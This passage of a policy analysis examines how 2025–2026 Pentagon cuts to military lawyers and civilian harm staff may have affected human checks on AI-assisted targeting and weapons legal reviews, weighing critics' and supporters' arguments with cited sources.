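On March 3, 2025, 13 senators wrote to Hegseth that the dismissals appeared to violate these statutes (Office of Senator Hirono, 2025). They argued that firing the top lawyers without cause interferes with legal advice at every level, because other judge advocates will conclude that their jobs depend on loyalty. They asked for the legal basis of the removals by March 13.

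The senators' reading is plausible but hard to enforce. The provisions they quote forbid interference with advice and do not mention dismissal. West recommends that Congress allow the removal of a Judge Advocate General only for good cause, which would hardly be necessary if the law already required good cause. The "roadblocks" remark supports the senators' reading because it suggests that Hegseth objected to what the lawyers might say. But to prove interference, someone would probably have to connect a dismissal to particular advice, and no such connection is public.

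The statutes also protect only lawyers' ability to give advice. A commander does not break them by rejecting that advice or, on the wording the senators quote, by never asking for it.

Section 506 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of the removal of a Judge Advocate General, with a reason, within five days after it takes effect. This makes an unexplained firing harder but does not prevent one. The requirement covers only the Judge Advocates General, so a senior lawyer at a combatant command could still lose a post without notice to Congress. West suggests giving each Judge Advocate General sole authority to assign and remove the service's other lawyers, but this would help those lawyers only if the Judge Advocate General were also secure from removal.

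### How many lawyers there are, and how many the Department lent out

In December 2025 Defense One asked the three services how many people worked in their legal corps. The Army did not answer. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* gives the other two services' replies, which include changes from the year before.

| Service | Uniformed lawyers, a year earlier | Uniformed lawyers, late 2025 | Civilian staff, a year earlier | Civilian staff, late 2025 |
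|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | About 1,227 | 1,236 | 1,022 | 996 |
| Navy | About 1,000 | About 1,030 | About 700 | About 550 |

The Navy lost about a fifth of its civilian legal staff, while the Air Force lost less than 3%. These figures include staff who are not lawyers, but uniformed lawyers may have to take on the work of civilians who leave. An official in the Department's legal community told Defense One that offices had been "bleeding people" for a year while the workload stayed the same, and that many had received approval to rehire for key jobs. The lack of an Army figure is a major omission because the Army's lawyers also advise commanders in combat.

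The headcounts may also overstate how many lawyers were available for military work. In August 2025 Hegseth authorized up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges at the Justice Department for renewable six-month terms. The Pentagon has separately lent lawyers to serve as special assistant US attorneys, who prosecute federal cases. Lawyers in both groups presumably still count as members of their corps.

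Far fewer than the 600 military lawyers authorized seem to have been sent. The Department does not appear to have published a total, but *DoD launches review of legal offices* (Federal News Network, 2026) put the number at "dozens" in March 2026. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) also gave "dozens" in June, for immigration judges and prosecutors together. The most precise public figure is for Memphis, where the Department assigned 20 lawyers as prosecutors in January 2026. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) refers to "roughly 600 military lawyers" in these roles, but that is probably the number authorized, not the number sent.

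The effect on targeting depends on how many lawyers were loaned and which ones. Six hundred would equal more than a quarter of the Air Force's and Navy's uniformed lawyers combined, although the loans could draw on other services too. A few dozen would be only a small percentage. There is no public breakdown by specialty, but Defense One described those sent to prosecute cases as often inexperienced. One of them, whom a federal judge in Minnesota held in contempt in February 2026, had never practiced in federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month. If most of the others were equally junior, the loans probably took few lawyers away from advising on strikes, though they may have delayed the training of some who would do so later.

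Critics also say the loans are illegal. West argues that loans for cases with no connection to the military breach the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the military to enforce civilian law. The services' regulations require a case to have such a connection before a military lawyer can prosecute it.

Congress took up the loans in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. In early June 2026, a House panel rejected a proposal to limit the use of military lawyers in civilian roles. Senator Elizabeth Warren then won bipartisan support in the Senate for a milder provision, which would require the Government Accountability Office to study whether the loans are hurting readiness and morale (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*). It is unclear whether the final bill kept the study, which might at last produce an official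 count.

### The March 2026 memo

On March 11, 2026, Hegseth ordered the military departments to review how they divide legal work. In a video, he called for a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of legal offices that he described as bloated and duplicative. He used drier language in the memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), writing that the services had duplicated effort and left reporting lines uncertain, and that military lawyers were doing work civilians could do.

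The memo includes a table with a recommended division of work between judge advocates and general counsels. Its main entries are these:

| Judge advocates | General counsels |
|---|---|
| Operational law, including the law of war | Acquisition and contract law |
| Intelligence, cyber and space law | Intellectual property and patents |
| Military justice and military investigations | Civilian personnel law |
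| Procurement and fiscal law in operational settings | Other procurement and fiscal law |
| Claims arising from military operations | Federal court cases and coordination with the Justice Department |

This division looks favorable to the uniformed lawyers on targeting. Judge Advocates General would issue controlling ("dispositive") legal opinions on the law of war, in coordination with their department's general counsel. Judge advocates would also handle fewer contracts and civilian personnel cases, leaving more time for commanders. The table does not list weapons legal reviews, which involve both acquisition law and the law of war.

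Hegseth also ordered that all recommendations preserve the statutory roles and independence of the Judge Advocates General. The same sentence protects the general counsels' role as the senior legal officer of each department, but the table makes each side senior in its own field. If a general counsel and a Judge Advocate General disagreed about whether a category of targets is lawful, the table would make the Judge Advocate General's opinion controlling. But the general counsel could cite the memo's main text to claim final authority as the department's senior lawyer.

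The table is also only a recommendation, and the secretary of a military department can depart from it after consulting the lawyers on both sides and the Department's general counsel. The two sides may share a few areas, such as standards of conduct and oversight of intelligence activities.

The instructions on supervision could affect individual lawyers more than the table does. Every lawyer would come under either a general counsel or a Judge Advocate General (for the Marines, the commandant's legal adviser), and would be rated within the same chain. A judge advocate under a general counsel would have more reason to worry about what a political appointee thinks than one rated by other uniformed lawyers.

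Reactions to the memo depended largely on what people thought Hegseth intended. The official who spoke to Defense One suspected a plan to move more legal decisions to general counsels, who might be more responsive to political leaders. The table shows little evidence of such a plan for operational law. Sean Timmons, a lawyer in private practice, told Federal News Network that the real aim was to "thin out the ranks" and push out people with long experience. He agreed that some of the work overlaps and that a clearer division could make sense, but said the services could leave legal posts empty and move the money elsewhere.

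Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, was more sympathetic. He thought clearer lines were needed and hoped the Department would keep the same number of judge advocates but place them closer to commanders. If that happened, the reorganization could improve the legal check on strikes. One obstacle is training. West noted that judge advocates have a career path for specializing in military justice but not in operational law.

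Hegseth's complaint about lawyers doing civilian work is also hard to reconcile with the loans of judge advocates he had approved to the Justice Department, where they were working as prosecutors and immigration judges. His own table assigns coordination with that department to general counsels.

The services had 45 days, until April 25, to report on their legal offices and propose any changes. Their plans had to schedule those changes to finish by September 11, six months after the memo. At least one service submitted its plan in April, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system*. The Department would not describe the services' findings. No service appears to have announced what it had changed by the September deadline, so it is not publicly known whether any lawyers who advise on strikes now report to someone different.

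### The May 2026 panel and the body it replaced

Hegseth ordered the second review in a memo of May 8, 2026, two weeks after the services' reports were due. The memo created a panel to study the whole military legal system on a continuing basis. Earl Matthews, the Department's general counsel, was to convene the panel, which would report to Hegseth. The Department did not say who else would serve. It also did not release the memo, but Defense One obtained a copy. Hegseth wrote in the memo that the review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the Department's legal experts.

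Most of the panel's stated agenda concerns military justice, meaning how the armed forces investigate and try their own members. In the video announcing the panel, Hegseth said it would compare the services with the Justice Department and the best state criminal justice systems. This area has problems. Ira Rushing, a National Guard lawyer, told Military Times that boards reviewing discharges were taking a year and boards correcting military records nearly two.

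The panel's remit also covers "command advice", which could include advice on strikes. The panel, which is under a political appointee, could therefore recommend changes to how judge advocates advise commanders. Eugene Fidell, who teaches military justice at Yale, pointed out that the panel could also shape the laws the Department asks Congress to pass.

Congress had already created an independent body for part of this work, the Military Justice Review Panel. Its 13 members served eight-year terms and were chosen by officials in all three branches of government, and it reported to Congress. The panel delivered its first review in December 2024. According to Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel*, the Department ordered the panel to stop work on March 7, 2025, and reassigned most of its staff. By the end of April it had told the members, without explanation,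 that their service had "concluded". The panel still sent Congress a final report on May 8, exactly a year before Hegseth's memo creating the new one.

The law that established the older panel is still in force. The Department had reportedly asked for nominations for new members, but it had not restored the panel when the article was published in 2026. The panel's statutory job was to review how the military's criminal code works, although Defense One described it as overseeing the Department's legal community. Closing it removed an independent check on courts-martial but did not change the legal review of targets, because the panel did not supervise legal advice on strikes.

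Lepper argued that Hegseth was taking oversight of military lawyers away from Congress by replacing the old panel with his own. That fairly describes the change in who receives the reports. The effect on legal advice will depend on what the new panel recommends, and the panel may not have made much progress. On November 4, 2026, six months after Hegseth ordered the review, the Department's news story about the panel's work was still headlined *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (Semblen, 2026).

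## The case that the cuts weakened the checks on AI-assisted targeting

Critics of the cuts argue that a check on AI can weaken even if no rule on AI changes, because rules about human judgment depend on the people who apply them. Few critics make the whole argument. Some write about civilian deaths or the rule of law without mentioning AI, while others write about AI and leave out the lawyers. Just Security's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos* (2026) comes closest. It connects the removal of the top military lawyers, the push for faster AI-assisted targeting and the loss of the civilian harm offices, and concludes that the risk of error has risen.

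### The argument step by step

Pieced together from the people who hold it, the argument runs like this:

1. The Department's rules require people to exercise judgment over what AI systems produce.
2. AI raises the number of proposed targets and the speed at which they reach those people.
3. People who are short of time or information tend to accept the machine's answer.
4. The cuts removed staff who supplied knowledge of civilians, challenged identifications and recorded errors. The dismissals told the remaining lawyers what an objection might cost them.
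5. Each target therefore gets less scrutiny, although the rules on AI are the same.

The rules in step 1 are loose. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the Department's 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is still in effect and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Guidelines on AI from 2020 use almost the same phrase. The directive does not specify what counts as appropriate, so in practice a lot depends on who the staff and commanders are. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command. The critics agree, but complain that those people have lost much of their help.

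On step 2, General Kurilla, who had asked Hegseth to keep the civilian harm program, said in 2026 that Central Command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) puts that at about ten times what the military could process before Maven. Sarah Wilbanks, who co-wrote the article, works on military AI at the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The article concedes that AI may not have made the pace of the Iran campaign possible.

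Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, makes the fullest case for step 3 in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She argues that putting a human in the loop is not a solution in itself. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes labeled an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew shot it down, killing 290 people, despite having contradictory data in front of them. The incident shows that people can fail to correct a machine, but it doesn't show that a civilian harm adviser would have done better.

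Which precautions are feasible in an attack depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that any military that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use the lack of time as a legal excuse for skipping precautions.

This argument holds even if AI is more accurate than human analysts. Suppose analysts propose 100 targets and get 10% of them wrong, while software proposes 1,000 and gets 5% wrong. The software has half the error rate but produces 50 errors instead of 10, and someone has to catch them. Crootof doubts that AI companies can be relied on to catch these errors, because military contractors normally have every incentive to talk up their products.

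The cuts could have reduced scrutiny at steps 4 and 5 through lost capacity, lost independence or lost learning. Each would leave different evidence.

### Lost capacity

Former program staff told ProPublica in March 2026 that they would have started mapping Iran's infrastructure and the movements of ordinary Iranians months before a war, once the order to plan arrived. They said they would also have checked and updated the no-strike list.

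Software makes this preparation more important, because Maven can't use information about civilians that nobody has collected. According to another article in Just Security, military AI without such data "will only reinforce biases and blindspots".

Some of the staff worked more directly on strikes. In April 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen wrote to Hegseth that the Department had removed civilian harm specialists from "target development strike teams". Their letter, released by Senator Luján's office (2026), also describes the closure of the entire civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command, which handles some of the military's most sensitive counterterrorism missions.

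Rough arithmetic suggests that the loss of civilian harm staff would matter most for work done before the strikes. If ten of these staff at Central Command had each worked 12 hours on a day with 1,000 targets, they would have had about seven minutes per target. One person would have had 43 seconds. Neither is long enough to find out what a building is used for, so even the old team could not have checked every target at that pace. Correcting an entry on the no-strike list beforehand would have helped more, because it protects the site every time someone searches the list.

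If capacity fell, entries on no-strike lists should be older on average, and fewer target folders should include a study of nearby civilians. Strikes should more often hit places that ordinary maps or commercial imagery would have shown to be civilian. Staff would probably also send fewer proposed targets back for more work, although better software could have the same effect.

Most of this evidence is in classified records. But one would also expect commands to look for replacements once a major war began, and ProPublica reported that Central Command refilled "a handful" of the lost positions to help with the Iran campaign. This suggests the command still saw a need for the work, but also that the wartime shortage was less severe than the peacetime figure of one person implies.

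### Lost independence

The dismissals could weaken legal review even if nobody orders a lawyer to approve a strike, if lawyers take them to mean that objecting is risky. Steven Lepper, the retired Air Force lawyer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Hegseth's "roadblocks" remark implied "that legal oversight is expendable". In a letter published as Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), more than 100 legal scholars and practitioners made the broader claim that replacing the Judge Advocates General was "directly undermining legal oversight of combat operations".

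Lepper also helped found the Former JAGs Working Group, more than 30 former military lawyers who organized after the February 2025 dismissals. The group believes that the Department is dismantling its normal legal guardrails, according to the ABA Journal. It describes most clearly the pressure on the military lawyers on loan as immigration judges. It says a civilian judge whose independence is compromised can resign, but a judge advocate can't simply resign and may be punished for disobeying orders. The same is true of a judge advocate advising on strikes, though the group was not making that point.

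The connection to AI is mostly an inference. When software delivers a long ranked list of targets, a lawyer who questions the evidence for one of them slows a process that the Department wants to speed up. Those questions also matter more, because the lawyer may not know how the software produced its recommendation. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to Special Operations Command, was discussing AI, not the dismissals, when he told Lyngaas that legal experts will be needed more and more at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it.

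Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles already kept lawyers in tactical units from being bulwarks against misuse of the military. If so, the dismissals removed less legal independence than critics suggest, at least at that level.

If lawyers did become more cautious, they would probably put fewer objections in writing and give more advice only orally. Commanders might consult lawyers later or overrule them more often, and experienced operational lawyers might leave or ask for other work. But a drop in objections could also result from Hegseth's looser rules of engagement, because a strike that used to break a rule may now be allowed. The critics have not pointed to better evidence, such as a comparison of legal advice on similar targets before and after the dismissals, or testimony from lawyers who held back.

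### Lost learning

The best example of what a command could learn from the program comes from Joint Special Operations Command. In late 2024 and early 2025, Admiral Frank Bradley, then its commander, ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at errant strikes that had killed civilians and required changes based on the findings. This account comes from the notes of Wes Bryant, who worked closely with Bradley's staff while at the Center. Bryant told ProPublica that commands usually reacted at first by denying they had killed any civilians.

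Failing to learn from a mistake could do more harm with AI, because a badly trained model can repeat it at many sites. Wilbanks warns that a growing volume of AI-enabled operations may put more strain on harm assessments and after-action reviews, just as the Department has cut the resources for both.

By then the Center had already been "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen, a current defense official told The Intercept. The Center's annual report describes a classified study of lessons from that campaign, but Bryant called the Center's input "nominal".

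If the military were learning less, the same kinds of error would recur, assessments would come late or not at all, and nobody would correct the databases after a bad strike. The military's count of civilian deaths would also fall further below the counts of outside monitors.

That gap existed long before the cuts. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) point out in *From Promise to Peril* that even with civilian harm procedures in place, the US military acknowledged only a "vanishingly small number" of cases. It would be more useful to compare the gap with the number of strikes before and after the cuts. Lost learning would also take time to show up, and might do more damage in the next war than in the current one.

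### Which critics make a claim about AI

In a letter of March 11, 2026, released by Senator Peters's office (2026), 46 senators raised the use of AI to select targets in Iran, the civilian harm cuts and the removal of senior military lawyers. They were the largest group of critics to raise all three together. They asked Hegseth what human verification AI-generated targets received and how Central Command had made up for its lost staff, but they didn't claim that the cuts had weakened checks on AI.

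| Critics | What they think the Department weakened | Do they connect it to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Warfighter" essay in Just Security | Legal advice and civilian harm work | Yes |
| Crootof | Civilian harm work | Yes |
| Wilbanks's article in Just Security | Civilian harm work, especially assessments and reviews | Yes |
| 46 senators, via Senator Peters's office | Legal advice and civilian harm work | They raise both subjects and ask about verification |
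| Warren and Van Hollen, via Senator Luján's office | Civilian harm work | Only by asking whether AI helped choose the targets of two strikes |
| Thompson and colleagues | Investigations, learning and help for victims | In passing |
| Over 100 law experts, in Just Security | Legal advice and civilian harm work | No |
| Bryant, in ProPublica and The Intercept | Civilian harm work | No |
| Former JAGs Working Group, in the ABA Journal | Legal advice | No |

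Crootof also signed the law experts' letter, and so has criticized both the civilian harm cuts and the replacement of the top lawyers, but connects only the cuts to AI. Crootof overstates the cuts by writing that the Department scrapped its civilian harm policies and closed the institutions, since the main policy and the Center both still exist.

The Center for Civilians in Conflict was late to make the argument about AI. In July 2025, Hunke made the organization's case for the program on moral and strategic grounds, without mentioning AI. The organization isn't opposed to military AI as such. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink, a researcher at the organization, saw potential for AI to help militaries reduce civilian casualties.

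### The weakest premise

The argument is weak if the staff who left never checked the software's output before a strike, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did. They could only advise, and many of their teams were new. Crow and Warren noted in their July 2026 letter, citing the inspector general, that Central Command still had no civilian harm regulation of its own in February 2025.

Some of the people closest to the program share the doubt. In March 2026 current and former officials told ProPublica that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. But by July, current and former program staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a stronger team could have helped avoid casualties in Yemen and Iran. One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed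 Center. If that is right, the problem is the leadership's attitude more than staffing, and rehiring would not fix it.

The critics' most direct answer is that some specialists did work where targets were developed. Bradley's command had an embedded three-person team, and Senators Warren and Van Hollen wrote of specialists on the strike teams. But the senators were relying on press reports, and they evidently didn't know how common the arrangement was, since they asked Hegseth in their letter how far the number of specialists in Central Command's "strike cells" had fallen.

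A better answer is that the staff could act as a check without reviewing the software's output before a strike, because they worked on the information used for both targeting software and strikes. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Military Times reported that former military officials blamed the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven. The officials were defending AI, but their account supports the critics, because the civilian harm program's job included keeping information about civilian sites current.

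This version of the premise is easier to defend, but it still needs evidence that the staff's corrections reached the databases Maven draws on. The civilian harm program was also never the only source of corrections, since a well-staffed Defense Intelligence Agency could have caught an outdated entry on its own.

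## The case that the checks remain largely intact

Supporters of the cuts, and some officers who take no public side on them, argue that the civilian harm program is one part of a much larger system. Intelligence agencies, targeting staffs, commanders and lawyers checked strikes before the program existed and still do. A target recommended by software must go through the same reviewers and meet the same legal tests as any other.

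No official seems to have made this whole case in one place. Hegseth, the policy office, the Army's leaders and serving commanders each supply part of it, and a few lawyers outside government support the part about judge advocates. Most of them don't mention AI. Put together, their argument is that the law has not changed, the people with authority under it are still in their jobs, and the staff who left were recent additions who advised on work that others already did. On this view, AI also gives the remaining staff better information than they had before.

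### The law and the people who apply it

The Department's 2020 directive on the law of war predates the civilian harm program by two years, and both the directive and the Department's instruction on civilian harm remain in force. In comments to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Joint Staff wrote that the Department "already complies with federal law" on civilian harm. It described the 2022 action plan as a response to a congressional mandate to "expand and strengthen" such efforts. On that reading, the Department would still meet its legal obligations without the plan. The inspector general disputes this for the two federal statutes. It is easier to defend for the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions but not to set up a center or a red team.

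But an attacker can obey the law of war and still make more mistakes. The law requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the people and information available, so a command with fewer analysts may be able to check less without breaking the law. The argument for continuity is therefore much stronger about legality than about how many errors get through.

Hegseth made the broadest claim in March 2026, when he said that "no nation takes more precautions" against targeting civilians (Government Executive, 2026). He had earlier promised "no stupid rules of engagement", and he softened his tone as facts emerged about a strike on a school in Iran, according to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran* (2026). The two statements can be consistent, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. But he named no particular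 safeguard in the remarks these outlets quote.

On March 12, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked General Alexus Grynkewich, the head of European Command, how the cuts had affected his work. "They have not affected my ability to prevent civilian harm," he replied, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States European Command* (2026). He said that preventing harm was "embedded in the targeting process" and in military culture. He said that as a fighter pilot, he had judged before every weapon release whether civilians might be harmed and whether that harm was proportional. At headquarters, he said, staff regularly update the imagery and intelligence on a target.

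Grynkewich has also worked on targeting at Central Command, and he co-wrote a paper that called the civilian harm program a "watershed", as Defense One reported. But he was answering for European Command, which supported the Iran campaign rather than running it.

Admiral Cooper, whose command did run it, made a similar argument to Senator Mark Kelly in May. He said Central Command had moved from "compliance to culture" in protecting civilians and that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people took part. The nine staff who left the civilian harm team still worked on safeguards in other roles, according to a transcript from Kelly's office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). Cooper also cited more than 100 warnings to Iranians that they might be used as human shields.

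If the nine do the same work under new titles, the fall from ten to one overstates the loss. The Daily Herald's *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* offers some support for this. In it, Wes Bryant, then still at the Center, said that some commanders were rewriting job descriptions to keep staff they valued. But when Kelly asked what the nine had done on the old team, Cooper credited them with a key role in building the culture he now relies on. That culture can outlast the nine's time on the team, but officers change posts every few years, and someone has to teach it to their replacements.

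Hegseth also let commanders approve strikes without asking higher authorities. Supporters say the change removes bottlenecks that made US forces miss chances to hit adversaries and protect troops, according to The Washington Post (2025). A commander still has to approve the strike and can still consult a lawyer, but fewer people above the commander see it first.

Hegseth's March 2026 memo leaves operational law to judge advocates, and the Air Force and Navy have about as many judge advocates as before. Hegseth said he wanted them free to advise commanders in the field, "where seconds and minutes count". Aaron Brynildson, the former judge advocate who favors a clearer split, also wanted more judge advocates trained in space and cyber law, according to Defense One. Frank Rosenblatt, a critic of Hegseth who heads the National Institute of Military Justice, conceded to Stars and Stripes (2026)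 that some legal functions had probably become bloated.

Commanders could already override a lawyer's advice before 2025, so the lawyers' formal power has not changed. But Brynildson was talking about how work is divided, and dividing it better would not reassure a lawyer who is afraid to object.

### A new program with no veto

The Center was less than two years old when the cuts began, and a defense official told The Intercept (2026) that it was just "hitting its stride" in late 2024. The program also could not stop a strike. Bryant, now one of the strongest critics of the cuts, told the Daily Herald that neither the Center nor the wider program made decisions before a planned strike or conducted legal reviews.

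The program's supporters stressed its advisory role when they were trying to save it. In The Washington Post's *Trump moves to close Pentagon office focused on curbing civilian deaths*, officials described it as a source of information for commanders and tried to counter the perception that it constrained them. A senior defense official said it "certainly doesn't prevent you from 'taking the gloves off'". Defenders of the cuts can cite these statements to argue that removing an adviser leaves no gap in the approval process. Critics can reply that advice, including legal advice, can change a decision without being binding.

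Efforts to protect civilians also predate 2022. In 2016 an executive order described measures to take before and after strikes. Central Command issued its own policy that year, stressing training in the law, awareness of the battlefield and feasible precautions. In 2018 it added a uniform process for handling allegations of civilian casualties. The best evidence that targeting worked without the program is the DoD Inspector General's May 2021 finding that the command had followed its procedures before strikes.

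But that August, a US strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. Military officials told The Washington Post that confirmation bias had contributed. The Department found that the same bias contributed to a civilian's death in Syria in 2023, after the civilian harm program had begun. So the older safeguards failed to prevent some serious errors, and the new program did not stop them all in its first year.

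### The claim that the program was redundant

The Army's leaders argued that the program duplicated work done elsewhere. Besides the acting secretary's February 2025 memo, an undated Army draft described "redundancies" with other commands and suggested moving the resources to "other war fighting priorities", the Daily Herald reported. In June 2025 the Army folded the Center into its policy offices. One Army official presented the move as streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining", according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

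Army Secretary Driscoll made a milder version of this case to Congress in May 2026, saying that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and suggesting that restructuring explained some of the disruption. Representative Adam Smith replied that the program "seems like it's being gutted", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

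The published excerpts from the Army's memos do not list the duplicated tasks, but one can compare the program's work with that of the staff who would otherwise do it.

| Task | Who else does it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Describing where civilians live and work | The Defense Intelligence Agency, which the Department designated to produce this analysis | Commands lacked intelligence products that used it in early 2025 |
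| Estimating harm to people near a target | Certified collateral damage analysts | The estimate assumes that the target is correctly identified |
| Challenging the identification | The analysts who built the folder, and agencies that vet some folders | The analysts are checking their own work, and vetting is optional |
| Assessing reports of harm | Investigators and lawyers at each command | Other commands may not learn of the error |

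The redundancy claim is strongest for estimating harm, where the older method and its analysts remain. The Joint Staff's comments to the DoD Inspector General also give it some support. Only two Joint Staff posts were assigned to civilian harm work, and other staff handled the subject alongside their main jobs.

The Army's claim of duplication is weakest for red teams, which repeat some of the first analyst's work on purpose because the first identification may be wrong. The claim also fits poorly with how the program was organized, since the Center existed partly so that each command would not have to maintain all the expertise itself. If the Center and the command teams did overlap, the Department could have kept one of them, but it cut both.

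### AI as an aid to compliance

AI could make up for some of the lost staff, because software can compare far more data than a team of analysts. Speed was much of the benefit Admiral Cooper described in March 2026, when he said that AI tools "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and help leaders make smarter decisions (quoted in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?*, 2026).

Megan Ezekannagha, a national security law fellow, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) that AI does not change what the law requires. The article is about counterfire (finding and attacking enemy artillery) and covers three AI systems, including Maven. "Properly employed", AI can "strengthen compliance" by improving target validation and reducing uncertainty, according to the passage quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026).

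Counterfire is a favorable case because a gun reveals where and what it is when it fires, so the data are very recent. But faster processing doesn't correct an old record of what a building is used for. Software could help here too, for example by comparing each target folder with the latest satellite image and flagging a new wall or playground, but public accounts of Maven do not describe such a check.

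Sarah Shoker, a former head of geopolitics at OpenAI, has said there are "scarcely any" military-specific evaluations of large language models, The Independent reported. Without such tests, it is hard to know whether a model improves target validation or just speeds it up.

### A third view: weak checks and the role of leaders

The checks may also have been weak before 2025, or may always have depended mainly on who was in charge. In either case, the cuts would have changed less than both sides say. This view has no prominent advocate, but there is evidence for both versions.

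According to Just Security, many of the DoD Inspector General's findings matched earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict on how the program worked under the Biden administration. Some of the gaps the Inspector General found affected targeting directly. For example, the Joint Staff had not standardized the confidence level intelligence had to meet before a commander could treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the action plan had asked only for standard terms. Either way, a commander who received a confidence score from software had no Department-wide threshold to compare it with, before or after the cuts.

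The Joint Staff also set no minimum standards for assessing reports of harm, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. In November 2021, the inspector general had already found that Central Command's and Special Operations Command's procedures for reporting possible law of war violations did not match Department policy.

Similar evidence suggests that leaders matter more than offices. The process that led to the program began during Trump's first term, when General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, oversaw a review of civilian protection as deaths rose in the air war against Islamic State. Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. Two people familiar with General Kurilla's comments told the Daily Herald that he asked for civilian harm staff to take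 part in targeting. A less interested commander could have excluded the same staff. Lawyers may depend on commanders similarly, which would fit Maurer's argument about lawyers in tactical units.

But commanders can use only the staff they have, and leaders in Washington control the posts, as Kurilla found. If the checks were weak because the program was unfinished, the main loss may be the checks the program would have developed by now.

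### Whether rules keep their effect with fewer people

The argument that the checks remain largely intact depends on rules remaining effective when fewer people apply them, or when those people feel less secure in their jobs. Some of the officials who provide evidence for this argument have acted as if they doubt that. Colby rejected a compliance plan but proposed rebuilding part of the program four months later. The Joint Staff insisted that the Department was meeting its legal duties, but it had warned about the risks of cutting the staff.

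The strongest argument against the claim that nobody is checking strikes is that the cuts did not affect most of the people who do so. The program was small, and many of its staff did not work on individual strikes. Analysts, targeting staff and commanders still handle every strike. They have legal duties of their own and lawyers to advise them.

It is less clear whether these people have time to do more. About 110,000 of the Department's roughly 795,000 civilian employees left after Hegseth ordered cuts in 2025, and the Department later refilled some 30,000 of the jobs, according to Defense One. There is no public figure for how many of those who left worked on targeting or intelligence. The Independent reported that hundreds of new locations were added to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the Iran war, and that Central Command's analysts may have had more work than they could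 handle.

The strongest argument that military lawyers remain a check is that professional habits change slowly. Keith Scherer, a former Air Force judge advocate, told Stars and Stripes that Hegseth wants to attract people who are "warrior first and a lawyer second". He expected the legal corps to look different after "a few accession cycles", or rounds of recruitment. If he is right, most of the lawyers who now advise on strikes learned the job under the old expectations and probably still work by them. This argument will weaken as new recruits replace them.

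## Whether weapons legal reviews still cover AI systems

A weapons legal review takes place before troops use a weapon, so it could catch a flawed AI system in time. The Judge Advocates General are formally in charge of most US reviews, so their dismissals in February 2025 are more directly relevant to this check than to legal advice on strikes. But there is no public evidence that reviews have since become fewer, slower or weaker. A bigger gap existed before the cuts. US rules require reviews of weapons, and software that only recommends targets probably doesn't count as a weapon.

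### How a US review works

Two Department of War directives require legal reviews of weapons. DoDD 2311.01, on the law of war, requires one for every new or modified weapon. DoDD 5000.01, on acquisition, requires an authorized attorney to check that weapons comply with US law, treaties and the law of war. Colonel Andrew McKee, the judge advocate for U.S. Army Europe-Africa, and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches at West Point, describe both rules in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The Department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still included both in August 2026 and showed no change to either since July 2022.

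The Department has no single reviewing body, and each service sets its own procedure, as the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in reply to a questionnaire. The table combines that account with McKee and Colclough's description of the Army and the U.S. Air Force's instruction *The Law of War* (2018). The Navy entries are based on rules from 2011.

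| Service | Office that handles the review | Answers to | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | National Security Law Division | Judge Advocate General | The Judge Advocate General may choose another office for specific systems |
| Navy | International and operational law office | Judge Advocate General | A separate arms control check, with advice from the general counsel's office |
| Air Force | Operations and International Law Directorate | Judge Advocate General | The general counsel's office reviews weapons in special access programs, which have extra secrecy |

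A review normally starts when the office developing or buying a weapon requests one, so the lawyers may never see a system that the office doesn't consider a weapon.

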